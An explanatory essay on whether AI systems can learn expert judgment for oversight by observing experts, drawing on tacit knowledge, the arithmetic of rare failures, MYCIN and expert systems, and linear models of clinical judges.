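# Can observing experts recover the judgment that safe oversight needs?

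## Expert judgment, observation and rare failures

Expert judgment is the ability of experienced people to make sound decisions in their own field, often faster than they can explain them. Inspectors, nurses, fire commanders and auditors catch failures that aren't on any checklist, and people who check the work of AI systems need a similar skill. One way to spread that skill would be to have an AI system learn it by watching experts at work for a long time.

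Suppose an inspector examines pumps before they go into service, about fifty on each of 220 working days, or 11,000 decisions a year. An AI system records everything she sees and does for five years, without questioning her or changing which pumps she inspects. In the sixth year, a pump arrives with a dangerous fault that she would have spotted. Would the AI system spot it too? The same question arises for an oversight assistant, meaning an AI system that helps people check high-stakes work, including the work of other AI systems.

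### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives cycling as an example. People keep their balance without knowing how, and some ride well with an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. People also recognise faces without being able to explain fully how. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used the result only as one clue among others.

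Polanyi also drew on an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. An expert can therefore have good judgment and still sincerely give a false account of her method, which is a reason to watch experts as well as interview them.

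Polanyi argued, in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that an apprentice who watches and emulates a master picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master does not explicitly know. But he also held that a student learns to diagnose disease only by practising under a teacher's guidance, and a system that merely records experts gets neither the practice nor the correction.

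Someone watching an expert can see a technique without seeing why it works, as a case from physics shows. Nintil, a website of essays, recounts how researchers in the United States failed to reproduce Soviet measurements on sapphire samples. The method relied partly on a thread coated with grease. A Soviet experimenter, Checkhov, sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A group in Glasgow copied the ear method and found by trial and error that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

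Observation might capture three things: an expert's action, the cues behind it, and her understanding of the domain. The pump inspector's action is to reject a pump. Her cues are the features of the situation that she uses, knowingly or not, such as a faint grinding sound while the gauge reads normal. Her understanding of how pumps fail tells her when the usual response is wrong. For example, if she knows that fresh grease can muffle a worn bearing, she will not trust a quiet pump that someone has just greased.

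Only the expert's action is sure to be in the recording. The cues may be there too if the microphone is good enough, but nothing marks which ones mattered, and researchers have developed interviews such as the critical decision method to identify them. The expert's understanding leaves the least evidence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. They changed the plan only if they found a flaw. At a routine fire the commander finds no flaw, so an observer sees the order but not the mental check that preceded it.

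### How often a rare failure turns up

Suppose that one pump in 10,000 has a dangerous fault, and that these faults fall evenly into ten kinds, such as a cracked housing or a mislabelled seal. Five years of recordings cover 55,000 decisions, so the expected count is 5.5 faults in total and 0.55 of each kind. For rare, independent events with an expected count of λ, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. The chance that the recordings contain no example of a given kind is therefore e<sup>−0.55</sup>, or about 58%.

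Each kind of failure has about a 58% chance of never appearing in five years. A fault in year six is therefore more likely than not to be of a kind absent from the recording. The chance that all ten kinds appear in the recording is about 1 in 5,400.

| Recording | Decisions | Expected examples of each kind | Chance that a given kind never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector, 5 years | 55,000 | 0.55 | 58% |
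| One inspector, 20 years | 220,000 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Twenty inspectors, 5 years | 1,100,000 | 11 | 0.002% |

Pooling recordings from many inspectors works well for failures of this frequency, provided that the inspectors all face the same kinds of fault. Rarer kinds can still be missed. A kind of failure that occurs once in a million decisions has a 33% chance of being absent from the recordings of all twenty inspectors. Real failures are also not divided evenly among kinds. If one common kind makes up half of the 5.5 failures, each of the other nine has a 74% chance of never appearing to any given inspector.

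The recording also contains errors. If an inspector catches four in every five faults, the five years of recording will include about 4.4 catches and 1.1 dangerous pumps marked as ordinary passes. Only an outcome label, a record of what later proved true of each pump, would reveal the missed faults.

The rarity of failures distorts testing as well as learning. If a perfect inspector rejects only the pumps with these faults, a model that passes every pump can agree with the inspector on 99.99% of decisions even if it has learned nothing about failure.

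### Experts who agree until the rare case

Missing examples matter more because routine decisions may not reveal how the expert would handle other cases. An example from the National Research Council's *Modeling Expertise* (1991), a chapter on how novices learn from experts, shows why. A trainee watches an expert at an instrument panel. Warning light A is flashing, dial B is off and the sound system gives tone C. The expert checks the power supply (action X), swaps a board (Y) and resets a gauge (Z).

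Everything the trainee saw fits three explanations. Each signal may call for its own action, the three signals may call for the three actions only as a set, or the expert may have recognised a particular fault, Q, for which X, Y and Z are the normal cure.

In an extended version of the example, the plant has two technicians and only two routine alarms. In one alarm, signals A, B and C appear together. In the other, a further signal, F, appears by itself and calls for action W. One technician follows a separate rule for each signal, and the other works out which fault is present.

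| Signals | Technician with separate rules | Technician who diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (routine) | X, Y and Z | X, Y and Z |
| F alone (routine) | W | W |
| A, B and F (rare) | X, Y and W | Stops the machine, because the pattern does not fit fault Q |

Ten years of routine alarms would not distinguish these two people, because repeated cases of A, B and C add no new information. A model trained by behavioural cloning, or predicting the expert's action from what the expert could see, could match both technicians perfectly on routine alarms and still do the wrong thing on the third row. Yuan (2026) makes the same point about expertise in general in the conceptual paper *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, arguing that similar actions can come from different reasoning. The table is enough to show that this can happen, but how often it happens in real work is an empirical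 question.

The National Research Council thought that a trainee who gets no explanations and merely links actions to conditions typically ends up with skills that do not transfer. But a learner that already knows a lot about machinery has reason to prefer the diagnostic reading before the rare case occurs, because it knows that alarms usually have a common cause.

### Separating aims from errors

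A long enough recording would eventually include the third row, but another difficulty would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including rare ones, could not work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person errs.

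Let π be a person's complete behaviour, and let R be what the person wants, expressed as a reward function that scores every action in every situation. A planner p, which contains all of the person's skill and bias, turns R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to find p and R. But any R is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. A person who pursues R competently also behaves exactly like a person who wants the reverse, −R, and gets every choice backwards.

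Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which beats almost anything her opponent Bob could have, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence to mean that he has the stronger hand.

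Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the reversed one, because adding two minus signs to a description barely lengthens it. They also argue that the very simplest explanations are absurd. In a talk on the result, Armstrong gave the example that people are fully rational and always make the best decision they could. This second claim rests on a conjecture that a sensible account of human bias must be long, and it is open to doubt. One could use similar tricks to split the history of the universe into absurd laws and absurd starting conditions, yet physicists still find usable laws. The reversal result does not depend on the conjecture.

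The result does not prevent an AI system from predicting the pump inspector's decisions, because prediction does not require working out what she wants. It becomes a problem when the system should do better than copy her. If she passes more pumps on Friday afternoons, she may be tired, or Friday's pumps may come from a better supplier. A system that predicts her will pass those pumps either way, but one meant to catch what she would catch on her best day has to determine which explanation is true.

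Background knowledge can supply some of the missing assumptions. For example, nobody would seriously think that the inspector wants pumps to explode. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. They take this as evidence that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such assumptions into a model by including two known kinds of human error: false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The model inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from moves in a simple grid world. A few moves were often consistent with more than one set of preferences.

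Wrong assumptions about why people make mistakes can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that accounts for people underestimating how long tasks take will classify this as a planning mistake, but one that attributes the delay to short-term thinking might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

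Shah and colleagues tried to learn the pattern of error from data instead. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the observer knew the demonstrator's goal in some tasks. With simulated demonstrators in small navigation problems, learning the pattern of error worked better than assuming a wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy they lost by using a neural network as the planner.

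The second assumption is more likely to hold in inspection than in most settings, because an employer knows what the inspector is there to do and outcome labels can reveal which of her passes were mistakes. But a failure that occurs once in nine years will provide few labels to learn from.

### Whether the expert had the chance to learn

The example has so far assumed that the inspector would have caught the fault in year six. Kahneman and Klein examined when confidence in an expert's judgment is justified. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the flaws of intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied its successes among people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

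Kahneman and Klein name two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning things a person could notice that have a stable link to what happens next. A burning building probably gives such signs before it collapses, while there are almost none for the future price of a single share. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

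Rare failures make the second condition harder to meet. Pumps behave regularly, and a cracked housing may well give the same signs every time. But at the rates above, an inspector meets each kind of failure only about once in nine years, and if she misses one, she may find out months later or never. Kahneman and Klein give the similar cases of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged, and of weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. They call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and regard it as the norm. Auditors, for instance, may be expert in accounts receivable but much weaker at recognizing signs of fraud.

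An expert's confidence also does not show where her skill ends. Kahneman and Klein found it an unreliable guide, because a hunch feels the same whether or not it comes from skill. A recording of a confident expert may therefore contain no knowledge about some kinds of failure, however well the AI system learns from it.

Experts have other ways to learn about rare events. Kahneman and Klein suggest that an experienced fire commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought, over years of thinking and talking about the work. The inspector may also know about cracked housings from a story a colleague told her long before the recording began. An observer can see that knowledge only if a cracked housing turns up.

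She may also catch a kind of fault that nobody has described to her, simply because the pump seems wrong. Kahneman and Klein list the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as one of the marks of authentic expertise. Observation is most promising here, because a sense of what is normal comes from ordinary cases, and the AI system has 55,000 of those. But a system that flags just 1% of sound pumps as odd will raise about 550 false alarms in five years, against 5.5 real failures. The inspector also notices odd pumps, and she passes most of them after a second look. Those second looks are probably far more common in the recording than failures are, and they may be its best evidence of how she tells a harmless oddity from a dangerous one.

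## Expert systems and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems are computer programs that perform a specialist's task using knowledge that people put into them, usually as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University wrote two of the best-known early ones, DENDRAL in the second half of the 1960s and MYCIN in the early 1970s. They asked experts what they knew, rather than trying to learn by watching them, and turned the answers into programs. Their work is therefore good evidence of how much expert judgment one can get by asking.

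Asking experts has a clear advantage over observing them when failures are rare. Five years of recordings may well contain no pump with a cracked housing, but an inspector who knows about that fault can describe it in a sentence.

### Building DENDRAL and MYCIN

DENDRAL worked out the structure of a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments an instrument breaks the molecule into. At first, its programmers wrote chemical facts directly into the code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, describes a function called WEIGHT that returned 12 for carbon. To save memory, the programmers included only the facts they expected to need, and new test cases kept exposing gaps. They had to rewrite the function for every new element or isotope, so they moved such facts into lists they could extend without changing the code.

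MYCIN advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It kept its medical knowledge in rules, separate from the program that applied them. A knowledge engineer, whose job is to turn what an expert knows into a form the program can use, typed each rule in near-English. The program translated the rule, printed its own version and asked for approval. It also asked how certain the conclusion was on a scale of 1 to 10. In plain words, rule 200 reads:

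> If the culture came from the blood, the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen), and it entered the body through the digestive tract, then it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.9).

During a consultation, MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was causing the infection. It looked up the rules that could answer the question, then the rules that could settle those rules' conditions, and so on until it reached facts that the doctor had to supply.

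If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). For example, one rule gives the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4 when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids. Another gives it 0.75 when the patient's white blood cell count is very low. For a patient who meets both conditions, the combined certainty is 0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.85.

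Once the team had settled on the basic concepts, they improved the rules in a repeating cycle:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the answers still make sense.
4. If they don't, the engineer discusses the problem with the expert and returns to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until a problem appears.
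6. If a substantial number of new cases raise no problem, the work stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The team saw the time this took as one of the main problems in building an expert system. They ran libraries of test cases overnight and wrote TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let doctors correct the rules themselves while looking at a case that MYCIN had got wrong. Working from a specific case focused the expert's attention well, but the doctors never used the whole program routinely. In *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991) attribute this largely to users needing to understand how expert systems work.

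### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on treating meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from hospital records. For each case, MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed drugs from the same written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

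| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which the treatment failed to cover a treatable organism (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
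| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered only ten cases, so it is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists on these cases than that it surpassed them.

The failures in the last column are more relevant to the problem of rare faults. Five of the seven came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, which everyone who had a failure missed. That group included the three people with the highest ratings, while the lowest-rated faculty specialist had no failures. Average ratings were a poor guide to who would catch a rare, dangerous case.

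MYCIN did identify the tuberculosis. Yu and colleagues point out that a doctor has to think of a disease to recognise it, whereas a rare disease stays in the program once someone has entered it. MYCIN systematically checked for subtle clues to tuberculosis, such as the patient having had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to hospital. Its rules combined specialists' experience with published cases and hundreds of records from three hospitals, so they did not depend on what any one doctor had seen.

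But the summaries given to MYCIN already contained the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results, so the evaluation did not test whether it could detect anything itself. In the pump example, this would be like giving the system the note "faint grinding sound, gauge normal" after someone had already done much of the expert work by writing it.

### Causes of the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped start DENDRAL, argued in 1977 that an expert system's power comes more from the knowledge it contains than from its reasoning techniques. If so, the rate at which engineers can get knowledge out of experts limits what they can build. Researchers called this limit the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because extracting knowledge was the slowest and least reliable part of the work. The term covers several difficulties.

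Experts often cannot state what they do, or why. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed. He reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Vlaanderen adds in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (1990) that experts can put some knowledge into words only when asked about it directly or while doing that part of the job.

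Experts can state such knowledge when given a suitable case. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff describes experts testing prototypes at companies that used his firm's software. When a new combination of circumstances made the program go wrong, an expert might immediately state a rule involving factors that the engineer had never heard of. Some knowledge that looks tacit may therefore only need the right prompt, and a designer can write one about a failure that no recording contains.

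People also describe their work as tidier than it is. D'Agapeyeff found that experts, once they relaxed, readily admitted that they wrote up their decisions as a neat series of logical steps only by convention. General practitioners with a full waiting room seemed to reach a diagnosis quickly from little information and then check that it fitted, although they could be reluctant to admit it. In another example, the law waived certain formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, but an expert at a financial institution might treat an estate of £5,200 the same way. An engineer who programmed the official limit would get the expert's practice wrong. Observation has an advantage here, because a record of past estates would show the limit the expert actually applied.

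Misunderstandings between the engineer and the expert cause further trouble. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the words that experts use with novices are probably not precise enough for solving hard problems. An engineer may also bring false assumptions. In a rule D'Agapeyeff gives for alerting schools to possible physical abuse, one condition is that the child's account of an injury is implausible. The experts knew that children sometimes lie to protect an abuser, whereas an outsider might expect a child in a safe place to tell the truth.

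Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, argue that the idea of transferring knowledge is misleading. In their view, the engineer builds a model of the expertise, and much of its content is created during the interviews. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, takes a similar view. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and he suggests that the label should have called them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. If this is right, one can test such a model only on new cases, not by comparing it with an original in the expert's head.

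Finally, large sets of rules become hard to keep consistent. The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty, and some needed to know how the program would use the rule. In the *E. coli* calculation above, for example, steroids and a low white cell count both matter because they point to weakened defences against infection, so an expert who writes one rule without seeing the other may count the same weakness twice.

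Software could catch some of these problems. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical content, compared each new rule with existing ones and reported direct contradictions. A gradual change in a term's meaning was harder to catch. Clancey found that "significance" in MYCIN had grown to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination.

Some causes of the bottleneck were social rather than intellectual. Vlaanderen notes that the experts on the early academic projects were team members and received credit in the papers. When companies began building systems to replace some of their experts' work, those experts feared for their jobs and prestige, and builders could no longer count on their help. Experts whom an AI system is recording could have the same fear.

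### Routine work and tough cases

The psychologist Robert Hoffman compared ways of eliciting knowledge in *The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology* (1987). He drew on work with experts who interpreted aerial photographs or planned military airlifts, and he judged each method partly by how many new pieces of information it produced per minute.

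Watching experts do familiar tasks showed how they usually worked, and the experts were comfortable with it, but it produced new information slowly. Unstructured interviews were slow too. Hoffman got more information per minute from constrained tasks, in which he limited the expert's time or information or told the expert to concentrate on a particular question. Tough cases were also productive and brought out subtle reasoning that routine work did not require.

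An AI system can watch experts for years at little cost, so a slow yield is less of a problem for it than it was for Hoffman. The difference in content matters more because, as with the two technicians, extra hours of routine work will not reveal what an expert uses only on tough cases. Hoffman recognised that tough cases are uncommon and that the engineer would often miss them, so he suggested giving the expert a tape recorder. Interviews such as the critical decision method address the same problem by taking an expert back through a difficult incident.

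### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey joined the project in 1975 and soon wrote an essay about why this rule was hard to understand. He knew what every word in it meant but not why the rule was correct.

Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN had only the child's age and the ban, without the causal steps between them, but this was enough for ordinary patients.

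Suppose, however, that a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline is there to prevent discoloured teeth will prescribe it anyway to save the child's life. MYCIN had no basis for making that decision. A ban that protects a child's teeth can have the same form as a ban that prevents a fatal reaction, so a doctor can't tell from the rules alone which one may be broken.

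An engineer could add an exception for life-threatening infections, but this works only for exceptions that someone has foreseen. Clancey describes a case that nobody had foreseen. *Coccidioides* meningitis, which patients normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, and newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms there. MYCIN's rules could not account for this, but a doctor could make sense of it because the disease still worked in the usual way and only its route to the patient had changed.

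A program in this position may also give no warning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

Observation alone would not solve the problem. Someone who watched thousands of consultations would see doctors withhold tetracycline from young children and would learn the same rule, again without the reason. If one doctor prescribed it in an emergency, the observer might think it was a mistake. Asking the doctors would help only some of the time, since many could not justify the rules they followed, so a pharmacology textbook may be the most reliable source for the reason.

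The tetracycline rule is not an isolated case. Wallis and Shortliffe explain that MYCIN's rules often leave out mechanisms for the sake of efficiency. One rule, for example, covers giving the drug carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but does not mention that the two work better in combination against a serious *Pseudomonas* infection.

The rules also lacked a strategy for working through a case. Clancey noticed this when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. If a student asked why the program considered one possibility before another, often the only answer was that someone had entered that rule first. When the team later reorganised the rules to include reasons and strategy, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the rules were for.

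How much experts rely on causal knowledge is open to dispute. Clancey himself thought that doctors rarely reason from causes in ordinary diagnosis, and that a student who always did so would be slow. He saw causal knowledge as a fallback for confusing cases and a way to check that a diagnosis fits. D'Agapeyeff went further and held that experts mostly use general rules of thumb even outside their direct experience. But a rule of thumb such as "saving a life comes before appearance" helps with tetracycline only if the doctor knows that the drug is banned because of its effect on appearance. Both men were generalising from the systems they had worked on, not from controlled tests.

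### Rules learned from diagnosed cases

If experts cannot state good rules, a program might find better ones in past cases. Michalski and Chilausky tested this on 15 soybean diseases in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980). One set of rules came from a plant pathologist, and a program derived another from 290 diagnosed cases, each described by 35 features of the plant and its surroundings. According to the figures usually quoted, the program's rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of 340 further cases, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules.

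The lower figure measures how well the pathologist's stated rules performed, not how well he could diagnose a plant himself. The experiment is therefore evidence of a gap between what experts can do and what they can explain, though it covers only one expert in one field.

It is weaker evidence for learning by observation, because the program never watched a pathologist at work. Each case came with its diagnosis, and people who understood plant disease had already decided which 35 features to record. *Knowledge Engineering* states that an engineer using past records can skip the work of finding the right concepts only if the terms in those records are good enough for solving the problem. A video of the pump inspector comes with no such list of features and no outcome labels.

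The soybean program also had about 19 training cases per disease on average, far more than five years of pump recordings would contain for a rare fault.

A few researchers did try to learn from experts at work, including the computer scientist Tom Gruber, who published his doctoral research as a book in 1989. His web page *Knowledge Acquisition* describes a program that followed experts through a task and then asked them to justify their decisions. In one experiment, it questioned a cardiac surgeon about a patient with signs of heart disease to learn how the surgeon ordered tests and treatments to keep risk low. The program needed some knowledge of diagnosis beforehand, and it relied on the surgeon being able to give reasons.

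### Disputes over the bottleneck

Some people who worked on expert systems thought the bottleneck was overstated. In *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck* (1988), Cullen and Bryman asked whether it was time to reassess the idea. Nwana and colleagues cite a 1989 British survey in which developers had difficulty organising the mass of material they got from experts, but did not regard getting it as a problem in itself.

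D'Agapeyeff makes the most detailed case, based on about 2,000 sets of rules that his company and its customers had written. He could not understand why anyone thought experts were inarticulate or easily bored, since a willing expert with good prompting would tire out any knowledge engineer. In one informal experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions. They agreed on drafts, though these were far from complete. A Finnish bank used about 3,000 rules to help decide on loans to farmers.

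D'Agapeyeff had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his company sold tools for building such systems, and he acknowledges that his evidence is mainly anecdotal. His examples also come largely from routine decisions, where users could tolerate an occasional mistake. They show that experts who want to help can say a great deal about common cases, but not whether they can say enough about rare and dangerous ones. In his experience, missing rules tended to come out only after a test case had failed.

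The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has made the opposite complaint about more recent AI. In a column for Communications of the ACM, he accepts that learning from examples was the right approach for tasks such as recognising faces, where people cannot explain what they do, but objects to using it where people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. He had heard of companies that turned their standard procedures into training data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching. The employee might discover some hidden patterns in how the company really works, but would learn the job very inefficiently.

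On this view, the pump inspector's employer should give the AI system the inspection manual and the records of past failures on the first day, then have it observe the inspector to learn what those documents leave out. Kambhampati acknowledged that nobody had a fully principled way of combining stated knowledge with learning. Language models have since removed part of the difficulty, because they can take in a manual as written.

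## Statistical models of clinical judges

The soybean program learned from cases labeled with the correct diagnosis. Psychologists had already tried something closer to watching an expert, fitting statistical models to an expert's decisions without any record of which were right. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using such models to find out what corn judges were looking for.

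This work produced the strongest early evidence for learning from experts' decisions, because the copy was often more accurate than the expert.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but the clinicians saw only the patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Many clinicians believed that they had to read these scores as a pattern and that simply adding them up would work badly, so the task seemed hard for a simple model.

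Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the clinicians and the models correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
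| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In 86% of the comparisons, the model was more accurate than the clinician it copied, though the margins were small. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% were still more accurate than their clinicians. When he used only a tenth of the patients for fitting, 72% were. At one hospital, all 29 models were more accurate than their clinicians, but at another the typical clinician scored 0.20 and the model 0.13.

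The last row of the table is an exception. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings was more accurate than the typical model of a single clinician, and a model of that average was no more accurate than the average itself. But this kind of average requires every clinician to rate every patient, so twenty pump inspectors who each examine different pumps do not provide one.

A model fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Goldberg therefore proposed copying the judge only where reliable outcome labels are missing, as they often are in inspection work.

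### Why a copy can beat the original

Suppose the pump inspector rates each pump's wear from two readings, noise and heat. She usually counts noise twice as heavily as heat, so her typical rating is 2 × noise + heat. Pump A has a noise reading of 4 and a heat reading of 2, which makes 10. Pump B has a reading of 3 for both, which makes 9. But she sees pump A at the end of a long shift and rates it 8 instead of 10, so she wrongly ranks pump B as more worn.

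Over several hundred pumps, such slips raise her ratings about as often as they lower them and are unrelated to the pump's noise or heat, so they largely cancel out when a statistician fits weights to her ratings. The fitted model gives pump A a 10 and pump B a 9, the ratings she would have given on a good day.

The gain is easy to calculate if her slips are purely random. Suppose her usual rule correlates 0.50 with actual wear, and her ratings correlate 0.80 with that rule. Her accuracy is then 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, while the model's is 0.50.

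Real experts also know things that a weighted sum leaves out, such as that a high score on one scale means something different when another is low. Goldberg used an equation that accounts for both effects:

> judge's accuracy = (model's accuracy × R) + K

R is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's predictions of them. K is the contribution of any valid knowledge that the weighted sum misses. For the typical clinician, the model's accuracy was 0.31 and R was 0.77. Replacing the clinician with the model therefore gained about 0.31 × 0.23, or 0.07, but lost all of K, which was about 0.05.

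The clinicians did have some real skill that the models failed to copy. The models won because they removed slightly more error than knowledge.

Goldberg's method in effect assumes that every departure from the weighted sum is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind about errors is unavoidable. It works well for errors caused by tiredness and distraction, but it doesn't correct mistakes built into the weights. If every inspector wrongly believes that heavy pumps are safer, the model will also rate them as safer.

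### How little the weights matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) questioned how much these models had learned from the experts, and compared them with models whose weights came from no expert. He and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

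| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
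| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in all five tasks, but random weights did about as well and equal weights did better every time. This is because changing the weights makes little difference to a sum as long as no cue changes direction. For example, if two cues X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

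This weakens Goldberg's result as evidence that a machine can learn an expert's judgment from her decisions. Most of the benefit came from adding up the right cues consistently, and people had already chosen those cues. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

He illustrates this with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the recorded features did predict survival. Copying the overall ratings would therefore have been nearly useless. The valuable part of the doctors' expertise was what they noticed, and extracting it took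 both their notes and the outcomes, which a recording of the pump inspector would mostly lack.

### Smaller gains over real experts

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later combined results from 78 papers of this kind, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and linear models of their judgments correlated 0.64.

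The models' advantage depended heavily on who was judging. The models beat novices by 0.11 and people with some training by 0.05, but experts by only 0.01. Experts' judgments also contained more valid information that the linear models missed. The models' advantage was also smaller when people had to find the cues themselves than when a researcher supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth suspected that people who found their own cues were using information the researchers had not thought to record.

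These figures probably make the models look a little better than they are, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated them without testing the models on new cases. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts.

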